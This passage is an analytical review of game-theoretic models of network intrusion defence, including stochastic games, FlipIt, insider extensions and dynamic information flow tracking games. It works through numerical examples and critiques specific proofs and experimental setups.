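Lying low and watching are best responses to each other, so the game has an equilibrium in which the intruder lies low and the defender watches, with a loss of 1 to the defender. In another equilibrium, the intruder destroys and the defender evicts, again as best responses to each other, and the defender's loss is 6. A third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, gives the defender a loss of 4.

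Suppose the defender could avoid this situation by paying 3 the day before for an emergency rebuild. The rebuild is worthwhile if the players would otherwise evict and destroy, but not if they would watch and lie low. So whether the defender should rebuild today depends on which equilibrium the analyst assumes for tomorrow.

With a fixed number of rounds, Farina's method works backwards from the last round and picks one equilibrium for each state. This always produces an equilibrium of the whole game, but different choices can produce different equilibria. With no fixed end, the iteration may not converge. A small change in the value of the next state can make an equilibrium disappear, and then the payoffs jump. Shapley's proof does not allow for such jumps.

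Every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, as Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 and Sobel later proved again in another way. Farina's proof starts from arbitrary stationary strategies. For each state and action, it calculates how much a player would gain by taking that action once and then returning to its strategy, and it shifts probability towards the actions that would bring a gain. Discounting ensures that these gains vary continuously with the strategies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the shift leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. Under that combination, no player can gain from any action in any state, so it is an equilibrium. But the proof gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium, and computing one is hard in general.

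Average payoffs are harder to handle because they can change abruptly with a small change in strategy. An intruder who strikes with probability one in a million each day will eventually strike, so if a strike changes the state permanently, the long-run average can jump when that probability falls to zero. In three papers published in 2000, Nicolas Vieille proved that two-player games still have approximate equilibria, in the sense that for any small number $\varepsilon$, the players have strategies from which neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. INFORMS's *Nicholas Vieille*, a prize citation from 2003, describes this as the answer to a fifty-year-old question. The question remains open for three or more players, but this matters little for a game between one defender and one intruder.

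### When the players cannot see the state

All these results assume that both players know the current state, and Sorin points out that the reduction to one-round games depends on this assumption. But a defender looking for an APT usually doesn't know which machines the intruder controls.

In *Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains*, Hespanha and Prandini (2001) studied two-player, possibly nonzero-sum games with a fixed number of rounds, in which each player receives only noisy measurements of the state. They proved that an equilibrium always exists if the players can randomise, with probabilities that depend on their own past measurements and actions, but may not exist if they cannot.

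Hespanha and Prandini's proof treats each complete plan, which specifies what to do after every possible sequence of measurements, as a single action. There are finitely many such plans, so the game becomes one very large payoff table, which must have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player's strategy is a lottery over complete plans. To convert each lottery into round-by-round probabilities, they take the plans still consistent with each history, weight them by their probability in the lottery, and calculate the share that would take each action.

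The table is far too large to use. For example, if a defender either gets an alarm or doesn't each day, and then decides whether to inspect, there are $2+4+8+16+32 = 62$ sequences of signals after which they have to decide over five days. A complete plan sets a decision for each sequence, so there are $2^{62}$ plans, or nearly five quintillion.

Hespanha and Prandini also derived a condition, similar to Shapley's equation, that holds exactly when a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. But it assigns values to a player's history instead of to the state. Players can't use it to solve the game backwards, because judging their current position requires estimating what the opponent has seen and done, which depends on the opponent's earlier strategy. Hespanha and Prandini had no efficient algorithm for the general problem. Later games make the problem more manageable by having the defender track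 a belief about the attacker.

### Lye and Wing's network

Paul Syverson suggested using stochastic games to reason about "good" and "evil" network nodes in 1997. *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002; journal version 2005) works out a concrete example. Its network has a public web server, a file server and a workstation. Each state records which programs run on each machine, whether the attacker has compromised an account or taken data, and how heavy the traffic is on each link. This gives about 4 billion possible states, from which Lye and Wing selected 18 by hand to cover three attacks: defacing the website, overloading the network from inside, and stealing data.

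They measured payoffs in minutes of repair work. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting the web service takes the administrator 10 minutes and gives the attacker 10 points. Their university department's network manager gave them estimates for restarting a service, but they chose the transition probabilities by intuition. They set the attacker's reward for stealing important data at 999 to reflect how serious the loss would be.

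Lye and Wing wrote the equilibrium conditions as a nonlinear program, an optimisation problem whose best solutions are the equilibria. Solving it took about 45 minutes on a computer of the time and produced one equilibrium. These are some of the state values:

| State | Attacker's value | Administrator's value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Attacker controls the web service | 197.4 | −206.4 |
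| Password sniffer on the web server | 716.3 | −715.1 |
| Same, with a sniffer detector installed | 148.2 | −185.4 |
| Attacker controls the workstation | 1065.5 | −1049.2 |

A sniffer is a program that captures passwords as they cross the network. Planting one does little immediate damage, but it puts the attacker close to the data, so this state is worth more than three times as much to the attacker as normal operation. Installing a detector removes most of that value. A one-shot game cannot represent these differences in value between states.

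The exact numbers are less reliable. Most of the value of controlling the workstation comes from the 999, which is not a repair time and also raises the values of earlier states. The game is also close to zero-sum. In normal operation the two sides' values differ by less than 2%, because the attacker's reward is mostly defined as the administrator's repair time. The largest absolute gap is in the state with the detector, where the administrator expects to lose 185 and the attacker expects to gain 148.

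Some of the strategies are harder to interpret than Lye and Wing suggest. An attacker who controls the web service should deface the website with probability 0.33, install a sniffer with probability 0.10 and do nothing with probability 0.57. Lye and Wing correctly conclude that defacing is about three times as likely as installing a sniffer, but they set aside doing nothing, which is the most likely choice.

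The model also assumes the administrator knows too much. Lye and Wing say the administrator doesn't know whether an attacker is present and cannot observe everything the attacker does. They represent an undetectable compromise by giving the administrator no actions in that state. But the administrator's strategy still depends on the true state. For example, once the attacker controls the web service, the administrator should remove the compromised account with probability 0.67, which assumes the administrator knows the break-in has succeeded.

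Lye and Wing count the possibility of several equilibria as an advantage over a zero-sum model, since each one would show the administrator another way a capable attacker might behave. This is useful for anticipating attacks but less so for choosing a defence, because the administrator still has to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing, as in the choice between watching and evicting.

### Sensors and interdependent machines

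Alpcan and Başar (2006), in *An Intrusion Detection Game with Limited Observations*, added to the game the sensor network that reports attacks to the defender. Their zero-sum model treats this network as a Markov chain, which moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. They solved an example numerically and also considered players with limited information, some of whom must learn a strategy from their own results as they play.

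*Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010), first presented in 2009, focused on how the loss of one node affects the others. Each of the $n$ nodes is either compromised or not, which gives $2^n$ states. In each round, the attacker may attack one node and the defender may defend one. If an attack fails, the network may return to its original state, with no compromised nodes, or the game may end.

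One part of the model describes how nodes contribute to each other's value. In a mobile phone network, for instance, a controller that manages several base stations matters more than any one of them, because they all stop working if it fails. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assign part of each node's value to the nodes it depends on. In their three-node example, node 1 keeps 90% of its own value and passes 10% to node 3. Node 2 keeps 70%, passing 20% to node 1 and 10% to node 3, while node 3 keeps everything. If every node has a value of 1 to begin with, the values after this redistribution are

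$$x_1 = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, \qquad x_2 = 0.7, \qquad x_3 = 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.$$

The total is still 3, but node 3 is now the most valuable because the other two partly depend on it. If the attacker takes node 1, node 3's value falls to 1.1, since node 1 no longer depends on it. A target's value can therefore depend on what the attacker has already taken.

The other part concerns vulnerability. Each node may receive support from others, and the probability that an attack on it succeeds rises linearly as this support falls. When the attacker compromises a supporting node, the nodes that relied on it become easier to compromise. The domain controller in the BRICKSTORM case fits this description, because its account database helped the intruders get into other machines.

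The game is zero-sum, so Shapley's theory gives it a single value in each state and optimal stationary strategies. But the number of states doubles with each additional node, and 20 nodes give more than a million. Both players know the network and which nodes are compromised. Nguyen and colleagues described their model as a first step and left incomplete information and nonzero-sum payoffs for later work. They considered nonzero-sum payoffs more realistic once the model includes the costs of attacking and monitoring. Their way of modelling networks is still in use, for example in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025).

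Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2010), in *Network Security Configurations*, moved to nonzero-sum payoffs. They used mathematical programming to characterise the equilibria, as Lye and Wing had done, and introduced security capacity, the largest payoff a player can achieve at an equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, this gives a defender an upper limit to plan with, but it doesn't ensure that the players will reach the best one.

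### FlipIt, a game of hidden control

*FlipIt: The Game of "Stealthy Takeover"* (van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, 2013) instead centres on hidden control. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a cryptographic key. Either can take control at any time by making a move called a flip, but each flip brings a deduction from that player's payoff. The defender might flip by reinstalling the server or replacing the key, and the attacker by breaking in again. Neither player knows who has control until it moves.

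In the periodic version, each side flips at fixed intervals, starting at a random time. Let the defender flip $\alpha$ times a day and the attacker $\beta$ times. If the defender is slower ($\alpha \leq \beta$), at most one of its flips falls between two consecutive flips by the attacker, and the probability that one does is $\alpha/\beta$. This flip comes halfway through the interval on average, so the defender then holds the resource for half of it. The defender's share of the time, $x$, is therefore

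$$x = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad \text{if } \alpha \leq \beta, \qquad x = 1 - \frac{\beta}{2\alpha} \quad \text{if } \alpha > \beta.$$

If a flip costs the defender $C_D$ and the attacker $C_A$, their average payoffs per day are

$$U_D = x - C_D\,\alpha, \qquad U_A = 1 - x - C_A\,\beta.$$

The shares of control add up to 1, but both sides also pay for their flips, so the game is nonzero-sum.

Suppose a flip costs the defender as much as 10 days of control are worth, and costs the attacker as much as 5. When the defender is the slower player, its payoff is $\alpha\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - C_D\right)$. If the bracket is positive, the defender wants to flip more often, and if it is negative, the defender wants to stop. At equilibrium the bracket has to be zero, so

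$$\beta = \frac{1}{2C_D} = \frac{1}{20},$$

or one flip every 20 days. The attacker's payoff is $1 - \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} - C_A\beta$, which is highest when $\alpha = 2C_A\beta^2$. This gives $\alpha = 1/40$, or one flip every 40 days. The defender controls the resource a quarter of the time, and its flips cost as much as this control is worth.

The same calculation shows what happens if the defender can make its flips cheaper, for instance by automating reinstallation, while the attacker's cost stays at 5:

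| Defender's cost per flip | Defender flips every | Attacker flips every | Defender's share of control | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 days | 20 days | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 days | 10 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 10 days | 20 days | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |

Halving the defender's cost per flip from 10 to 5 doubles its share of control, but the cost of flipping more often cancels the whole gain. The defender's net payoff is positive only when its flips cost less than the attacker's.

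Commitment can help the defender here, as in the inspection games. If each flip costs the defender 8 and the attacker 5, the defender's equilibrium payoff is zero. But if the defender can commit to flipping slightly more often than once every 10 days, then at any rate of attack, breaking in costs the attacker more than the control it gains is worth. The attacker gives up, and the defender keeps full control at a cost of about 0.8 a day, leaving a daily profit of about 0.2. As before, this works only if the commitment is credible.

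Periodic play is also weak against an attacker who finds out when the defender last flipped, because the attacker can predict the next flip and break in straight afterwards. *BG-FlipIn* notes that some later versions randomize the timing of flips to prevent attackers from exploiting this information.

### Adding an insider

*BG-FlipIn* extends the periodic game with an insider who can take or leak a share $\gamma$ of the resource while the defender controls it. The defender's payoff becomes $x(1-\gamma) - C_D\alpha$. A malicious insider steals for its own benefit, a corrupt one works for payment from the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks data by mistake. The defender knows only the probability of each type. The aim is to find one defence that works reasonably well against all three, so the defender doesn't have to investigate the insider or keep changing strategy.

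An insider affects how often both sides flip as well as how much is lost. With the original costs of 10 and 5, if a malicious insider for whom stealing costs little takes 20% of whatever the defender controls, control is worth less to the defender, so it flips every 62.5 days instead of every 40. The attacker can then slow down from every 20 days to every 25. The defender's share of control falls from 25% to 20%, and the attacker's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the insider isn't working for the attacker.

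The treatment of uncertainty is less convincing. In Harsanyi's approach, players know their own type and choose accordingly, but in *BG-FlipIn* the insider chooses a single $\gamma$ to maximise its average payoff across the types. Suppose stealing the whole resource would cost an insider 0.3, the attacker would pay a corrupt insider 0.32 for it, and malicious and corrupt insiders are equally likely. The defender controls the resource a quarter of the time, so a malicious insider would gain 0.25 and lose 0.05 overall, while a corrupt one would make a profit of 0.02. The average is negative, so in the model's equilibrium nobody steals anything, even though a corrupt insider who knew its own type would steal.

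FlipIt captures the defender's uncertainty about who is in control better than the stochastic games of 2002 to 2010, but it leaves out the intruder's route. Every flip succeeds and has the same cost. In the BRICKSTORM case, the intruders had compromised a web server, two domain controllers and a management console. If the defender had reinstalled only the console, the intruders could probably have returned to it from a domain controller with much less effort than the original break-in.

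## The first games on information-flow graphs, 2018 to 2019

The University of Washington group, with collaborators at Georgia Tech and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, included the intruder's route in its games from the start. In *DIFT Games*, Sahabandu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) presented what they call the first analytical model of DIFT against an attacker.

### Choosing where to tag

In that game, the traps are fixed in advance, and the defender chooses only where to start tagging. Sahabandu's dissertation sets out the rules. At each node, the attacker picks the next node or abandons the attack, and the defender tags the flow with some probability. The attacker never sees the tag. A tagged flow stays tagged. The model has no detection errors, so the defender always catches the attacker if a tagged flow reaches a trap.

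Take a node that is the defender's last chance, so that a flow tagged there will meet a trap before the target and an untagged flow will get through. Let the attacker gain $G$ by reaching the target and lose $L$ if caught. The defender loses $D$ if the attacker gets through and gains $R$ by catching it, and tagging costs $c$. Both players are indifferent between their options when the defender tags with probability $p$ and the attacker continues with probability $q$, where

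$$p = \frac{G}{G+L}, \qquad q = \frac{c}{R+D}.$$

This is the one-round inspection game again. With $G = L = 10$, $p$ is 0.5. It was 0.625 in the earlier example only because inspections missed one attack in five. On the graph, $c$ also varies between nodes, since tagging at a busy node means tracking more benign flows. If $c$ exceeds $R+D$ at a node, tagging there is never worthwhile, and the defender has to tag somewhere else on the route.

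The group tested this on a 12-node graph built from RAIN logs, in which the attacker wants to reach ScreenGrab, a process that captures the victim's screen. Node 10 carries 41% of all flows and node 8 carries 0.1%. The cost of tagging was set at 400 times a node's share of the flows, and all four gains and losses were set at 10. The cost is therefore 165 at node 10 and 0.4 at node 8, compared with an $R+D$ of 20. The defender should not tag flows at node 10, even if it has a trap, and should instead tag them at nodes with less traffic, before they reach node 10.

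| Traps at nodes | Defender tags at nodes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 10 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | −69.66 |
| 2, 4, 10 | 2, 8, 9 | −76.99 |
| 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | −62.40 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | −95.83 |

Sahabandu calls these payoffs averages, but they look like sums over 11 starting nodes, because in another run a defender who tagged nothing and lost 500 per successful attack scored −5,500. If they are sums, tagging nothing would score −110 here. Four traps that leave out node 10 do worse than three that include it, so the position of the traps matters more than their number. The result also depends on the stakes. If the attacker gains 500 and the defender loses 500 from a successful attack, tagging at node 10 becomes worthwhile, and the defender tags at the traps themselves with probability $500/510$, or about 0.98.

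A paper at the GameSec conference later in 2018 extended this game to attacks in several stages, but it also took the traps as given. *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (Weininger, Grover and colleagues, 2021) allowed graphs with cycles and scored tracking costs and detection separately, so that a defender can see the trade-off between them.

### Choosing traps and rules as well

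Moothedath and colleagues posted the next model as a preprint in 2018 and published it in a journal in December 2020. In this model, the defender chooses the tags, the traps and the security rules. Each rule allows or forbids a flow based on where it entered the system and where it is now. The defender catches a malicious flow at a node only if the flow has a tag, the node is a trap and the relevant rules are switched on.

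The attack has $M$ stages, each with its own set of destinations, and the attacker has to reach one destination from each set in order. Only the attacker knows the current stage, so it can behave differently when it returns to a node at a later stage, but the defender cannot change its probability of inspecting a given node between stages. In the BRICKSTORM case, a domain controller was first a target and then a stepping stone to the vCenter console, but a defender in this model would have to inspect it at the same rate both times.

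A state of the game consists of the entry point, the stage, the current node and the setting of every switch at that node. In a graph with $N$ nodes, each node can have up to $N$ rules, so it has $N+2$ switches. The game on the 30-node graph in the group's test therefore has more than 500 billion states.

Let $p_T(j)$ be the probability that the defender catches the attacker in stage $j$, and $p_R(j)$ the probability that the attacker reaches a destination of that stage. The payoffs are

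$$U_A = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(p_T(j)\,\alpha^A + p_R(j)\,\beta^A_j\big),$$

$$U_D = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(p_T(j)\,\alpha^D + p_R(j)\,\beta^D_j\big) - K(p_D).$$

Here $\alpha^A$ is the attacker's penalty for being caught, and $\beta^A_j$ is its reward for completing stage $j$. The defender's corresponding reward and loss are $\alpha^D$ and $\beta^D_j$. $K(p_D)$ is the expected cost of all the tags, traps and rules the defender uses. The costs of tags and traps rise with the traffic at a node.

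In the test, the four stages were worth 100, 200, 500 and 1,200 to the attacker, and the penalty for being caught was 2,000. If a caught attacker gets only the penalty, completing the first stage and stopping is worthwhile only with at least a 95% chance of avoiding detection. The whole attack is worth 2,000, so it needs only a 50% chance. Late rewards therefore favour attackers who complete the attack, which seems right for espionage.

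### The attacker's shortest path

Suppose the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the defender catches a malicious flow at node $i$, which is the product of the probabilities for the tag, the trap and the relevant rules. The probability of surviving a whole path is then

$$\prod_i (1-x_i).$$

The attacker's best response is to find the safest path to each possible destination and take the one worth the most. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes finding the safest path a standard shortest-path problem. The length of a path is the sum of $-\log(1-x_i)$ over its nodes, so the shortest path has the highest chance of survival. To make the attacker complete the stages in order, Sahabandu's dissertation uses one copy of the graph for each stage and lets the attacker cross to the next copy only at a destination. With 30 nodes and four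 stages, this graph has just 120 nodes plus a start and an exit.

The 2018 preprint uses $x_i$ as the length instead of $-\log(1-x_i)$. This is a good approximation when $x_i$ is small, but it can lead to the wrong path when $x_i$ is large. Suppose one route has a single node with a detection probability of 0.5, and another has two nodes with 0.26 each. The preprint's lengths are 0.50 and 0.52, so the attacker takes the first route, although the chance of survival is 0.50 there and $0.74^2$, or about 0.55, on the second. The exact lengths, 0.69 and 0.60, give the right order. With the test's payoffs, the mistake would reduce the value of the attack from about 190 to 0.

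The dissertation's chapter on this game, which presents the journal article's results, uses the exact lengths. The correction also matters for the defender, who may guard the attacker's actual route too lightly if they expect the attacker to take a different one.

### The defender's best response

The defender's problem is harder because it has to choose a set of checks at once. Moothedath and colleagues divide each inspection probability into small units, so that the defender chooses a set of units, and argue that the payoff is submodular, meaning that a unit adds less when the defender already has more of the others. For example, if every attack passes two nodes and the defender inspects at each with probability 0.5, the first node catches half of the attacks and the second catches only a quarter, because half never reach it. For submodular payoffs, a known algorithm finds a set with at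 least half the optimal payoff, using a number of payoff calculations proportional to the number of units.

The payoff in this model isn't submodular. Detection requires both a tag and a trap, so each makes the other more valuable. If the relevant rule is always on, raising the tag and trap probabilities at a node from 0 to 0.5 raises the detection probability from 0 to 0.25. Raising both from 0.5 to 1 adds another 0.75, three times as much as the first step. In the proof, Moothedath and colleagues subtract a unit where they should add one, and correcting the sign reverses the inequality they need. The dissertation has the same error.

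A simple repair is to treat the tag, trap and rules at a node as a single check that the defender switches on or off together. Checks at different nodes then have diminishing returns, at least when a path visits each node only once. But a guarantee of half the optimum still makes sense only if payoffs can't be negative. If the best possible payoff is −100, no strategy can achieve −50. Adding a constant to every payoff avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee. For example, if adding 2,000 makes all payoffs positive and the best original payoff is 1,900, the algorithm guarantees an original payoff of only −50.

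### Settling for a local correlated equilibrium

For single-stage attacks, the preprint links the Nash equilibrium to a minimum cut, an idea that Moothedath and colleagues carried over to their 2020 stochastic game. For multi-stage attacks, they look for a weaker solution because a Nash equilibrium is so hard to compute.

They use a version of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and privately tells each player which one to use, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In the earlier choice between watching and evicting, the mediator could toss a coin. On heads, it tells the defender to watch and the intruder to lie low, and on tails it tells the defender to evict and the intruder to destroy data. Both pairs are equilibria, so both players follow the advice, and the defender loses 3.5 on average.

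An attacker and a defender are unlikely to share a mediator, but the record of their joint play still approaches a correlated equilibrium if each side keeps adjusting its play to remove past regrets. The result is still hard for a defender to use, because the advice to each side is only good in combination with the advice to the other. If both sides in the example kept their own probabilities but chose their actions independently, the defender's average loss would rise from 3.5 to 5.

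The algorithm splits the two sides into many small players. The attacker becomes one player for each node in each stage, plus one that chooses the entry point. The defender becomes one player for each tag, each trap and each rule. With 30 nodes and four stages there are 181 players, plus one for every rule. All the attacker's players receive $U_A$ and all the defender's players receive $U_D$. They start with equal probabilities for all their actions and then repeat these steps:

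1. Each player draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. For every pair of its actions, it calculates what it would have earned so far by always playing the second when it actually played the first. The player for a trap, for instance, works out what the defender would have earned by setting the trap in all the rounds when it didn't.
3. It shifts probability towards the replacements that would have earned more.

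The play stops when the probabilities hardly change. Moothedath and colleagues prove that it gets within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium with high probability. The number of payoff calculations required grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, linearly with the number of stages, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The result is only local, because each small player considers changing its own action while all the others stay the same. Suppose the defender has no tags, traps or rules in use, and the attacker completes all four stages. Adding only a tag, a trap or a rule would catch nothing and lower the defender's payoff. No defender player gains by changing, and the attacker is already getting as much as it can, so this is a local equilibrium, with a defender payoff of −2,000. If traffic is the same at every node in the test graph, a complete check at the single entry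 point would catch every attack at a cost of about 53, giving a payoff of about 1,950. The definition allows either outcome, so satisfying it is little evidence of a good defence. A real defender could also easily switch on a tag, a trap and a rule together.

The reason for giving up on a Nash equilibrium is also weaker in the test game than in general. In the test game, each side's reward equals the other's loss, except for the defence costs, which depend only on the defender's strategy. If the attacker received the defender's spending as a bonus, the game would be zero-sum, and the attacker's best responses would stay the same because it can't influence the bonus. The test game therefore has the same equilibria as that zero-sum game, and all of them give the defender the same payoff. The test game is difficult mainly because it has so many possible strategies.

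### A red-team attack in the RAIN logs

The test data came from an exercise organised by DARPA, in which a red team (specialists hired to play the attacker) imitated a nation-state campaign against a company over three days. RAIN recorded the activity of the whole system. The researchers used the first day and divided it into four stages:

- **Initial compromise:** A phishing message led the victim to a website with advertisements from a malicious server, which exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser.
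- **Internal reconnaissance:** The attackers used common system tools to list running processes and collect network information.
- **Foothold:** They wrote a malicious program to disk, and when it ran it opened a backdoor.
- **Exfiltration:** They used the backdoor to send out the company's data continuously.

The raw graph had about 132,000 nodes and 2 million edges. The researchers traced flows upstream and downstream from the attack's known destinations, then merged files in the same directory and connections that used the same network socket. This left 30 nodes, eight of which were destinations, and one entry point.

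Moothedath and colleagues say that the pruning lost no relevant information, but it relied on knowing where the attack began and what it reached. A defender who knew this in advance would have little need for the game. The preprint's conclusion describes the framework as one for real-time detection. The dissertation omits "real-time" from its version of that conclusion, and its introduction describes the aim as analysing logs after the event, which fits the test better.

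Both sides' average payoffs settled within 200 rounds. The attacker's average was surprisingly low. The dissertation plots it on a scale from −2,010 to −1,970, and an average of −1,970 or less means that the defender caught at least 98.5% of attacks, even though an attacker who quits before completing a stage gets 0. This is probably because the player at the start can only choose an entry point and cannot stay away. If there is only one entry point and the defender always inspects it, the attacker loses before any other player can quit.

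If the attacker could stay away, inspecting every time would no longer be an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the one-round game. The high detection rate therefore probably reflects the rules of this test more than the value of the defence. Inspections in the model also never miss.

In another set of runs, the researchers multiplied all the defence costs by factors from 0.01 to 10. The defender's payoff fell as costs rose. They describe the decrease as exponential, but their graph has a logarithmic cost axis, on which a linear decrease would also curve downwards ever more steeply. The payoff of a defender who kept a single check, costing 53 before scaling, would fall from about 1,999 to 1,467 over this range. The researchers also assumed equal traffic at every node, although they note that RAIN's event counts could supply an estimate. They didn't compare the result with any other defence.

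### Detection errors and several attackers

The group moved to stochastic games in 2019. In *A game theoretic approach for dynamic information flow tracking with conditional branching*, Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues (2019) tested their game on NetRecon, another attack that RAIN had recorded. As Sahabandu's dissertation explains, a stochastic game can include false negatives and false positives, because the outcome of an inspection is random. An inspection no longer guarantees capture, and the attacker's best response is to maximise the probability of reaching a destination. A linear program finds the defender's best response.

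To find strategies that are best responses to each other, the researchers added a discount factor to the game and wrote the equilibrium conditions as a nonlinear program, as Lye and Wing had done. The program's objective is zero at an equilibrium. According to the dissertation's introduction, the method is guaranteed to converge, but the run on the NetRecon data stopped at a local optimum where the objective was 0.689. That is small compared with the rewards of 500 in this test, so the strategies may have been close to an equilibrium, but the method doesn't guarantee finding one because it can stop at a local optimum.

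In the other extension, Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games for Simultaneous Detection of Multiple Attackers*, the defender faces $K$ attackers, from small criminal gangs to nation-states. It sees $W$ tagged flows, of which $K$ are malicious and the rest benign, and can't tell which are which. Each type of attacker requires its own type of inspection, and the more capable the attacker, the more memory this uses. In every state, the defender has to keep within a total of $M$ units of memory:

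$$\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(i,k)\,C_k(i) \leq M,$$

where $p(i,k)$ is the probability of inspecting flow $i$ for attacker type $k$, and $C_k(i)$ is the memory this needs at the flow's current node. This changes the defender's problem from whether an inspection is worth its cost to which inspections deserve the available memory. Benign flows now matter directly, because inspecting one uses memory that could have gone to a malicious flow.

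However, the limit applies only to average memory use. If two inspections each need all the memory and the defender runs each with probability one half, average use stays within the limit. But if the defender decides on each inspection independently, it will try to run both a quarter of the time and need twice the memory it has.

Finding the defender's best response is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The researchers show that the problem again has diminishing returns, this time in a form that holds for continuous probabilities, and give an algorithm that achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the optimum, or about 63%. Each attacker's best response is again a shortest path, with lengths that depend on what the defender and the other attackers do. The researchers compute only best responses, not an equilibrium. Because the state lists the position of every tagged flow,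 the number of states grows very quickly, and a game with 30 nodes, two attackers and ten tagged flows has more than 600 trillion.

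## The 2020 model: a turn-based game with imperfect inspection

In the 2019 multi-attacker game, malicious flows are mixed with benign ones, and inspections are always correct. Moothedath and colleagues posted a different game as a preprint in 2020. Its inspections can miss a malicious flow or flag a benign one, but only one of the tagged flows is malicious. A revised version with almost the same rules appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2024.

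The defender has fewer decisions here than in the group's multi-stage game. Tagging has already happened and two error rates replace the security rules, so the defender only chooses what to inspect. The attack has a single stage, and the attacker wins by reaching any destination.

### States and moves

Let the information-flow graph have $N$ nodes, and let $W$ be the number of tagged flows. A state records whose turn it is and where every flow is:

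$$s = (x, v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_W), \qquad x \in \{A, D\}.$$

The letter $x$ is $D$ on the defender's turn and $A$ on the attacker's. Each $v_k$ is the node that flow $k$ has reached, $\phi$ if the flow has dropped out, or $\tau$ if an inspection has flagged it as malicious. The malicious flow comes first in the notation, but the defender doesn't know which flow it is.

On its turn, the defender inspects one flow or none. It cannot inspect a flow at an entry point. Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Game using Supervised Learning*, give the reason for the same rule in a related game with a single flow, which is that an attack has left too few traces at that point. An inspection never moves a flow, but it may condemn one:

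| Defender's action | Probability that the flow is condemned |
|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | 0 |
| Inspect the malicious flow | $1 - FN$ |
| Inspect a benign flow | $FP$ |

On its turn, the attacker either moves the malicious flow to a neighbouring node or quits. At the same time, each benign flow randomly moves to a neighbouring node or drops out, with probabilities that depend on its current node. The defender knows these probabilities from the system's normal operation.

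The game ends when the malicious flow reaches a destination, when an inspection condemns any flow, or when all $W$ flows have dropped out.

Because the players take turns, the defender inspects a flow at its current node. In the single-flow game both players choose at the same time, so the defender has to guess which node the attacker will enter next, and a wrong guess can cause a false alarm.

### Two rounds with three flows

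Suppose the nodes are whole machines and the attacker follows the route of the BRICKSTORM intruders, while two benign flows pass through the same network. The attacker opens by choosing the web server as its entry point. The benign flows start at a mail server and a login gateway, which are also entry points, so the defender can't inspect anything yet. All three flows then move on, and two full rounds follow:

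| Time | Turn | Malicious flow | Benign flow 1 | Benign flow 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Defender | first domain controller | file server | backup server | The defender inspects benign flow 1 and clears it |
| 4 | Attacker | first domain controller | file server | backup server | The attacker moves on, and so does benign flow 1, while benign flow 2 drops out |
| 5 | Defender | second domain controller | print server | $\phi$ | The defender inspects the malicious flow but clears it by mistake |
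| 6 | Attacker | second domain controller | print server | $\phi$ | The attacker moves to the vCenter console |
| 7 | None | vCenter console | archive | $\phi$ | The attacker has reached its destination and the game ends |

Let $FN = 0.2$ and $FP = 0.01$. If the defender picks one of the three flows at random at time 3, it catches the attacker with probability $0.8/3$, or about 27%, and raises a false alarm with probability $0.02/3$, or about 0.7%. Otherwise play continues.

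The attacker learns little from the inspection at time 3, because the positions at time 4 would be the same if the defender had inspected nothing. At time 5 the defender inspects the right flow but by chance fails to detect the attacker.

### Payoffs and the price of a false alarm

The defender gains $\alpha_D$ by catching the attacker and receives a negative payoff $\beta_D$ if the attack succeeds. The attacker receives a negative payoff $\alpha_A$ if caught and gains $\beta_A$ if it succeeds. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the defender catches the malicious flow, $p_R$ the probability that this flow reaches a destination, and $p_{FP}$ the probability that the defender condemns a benign flow. With $K$ for the expected cost of all inspections, the payoffs are

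$$U_D = p_T\,\alpha_D + (p_R + p_{FP})\,\beta_D - K,$$

$$U_A = p_T\,\alpha_A + (p_R + p_{FP})\,\beta_A.$$

If all flows drop out, the attacker gets 0 and the defender loses only its inspection costs. The group's tests set each reward and loss to 1,000. With these values and a cost of 10 per inspection, the play in the table gives the attacker 1,000 and the defender −1,020.

A false alarm therefore counts as a full win for the attacker. In the single-flow game, Moothedath and colleagues justify this by arguing that a defender who judges a benign flow malicious believes it has caught the attacker and stops looking. That may happen in some investigations, but in a security centre where half the alerts are false, analysts would go on to the next alert.

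The rule makes early inspections riskier than late ones. When the attacker is one move from its destination, condemning a benign flow makes no difference, because the attack was about to succeed anyway. But if the defender would have had one more chance to inspect the right flow, that chance has an expected payoff of $0.8 \times 1{,}000 - 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 600$ before costs. A false alarm gives −1,000 instead, so it lowers the defender's expected payoff by 1,600.

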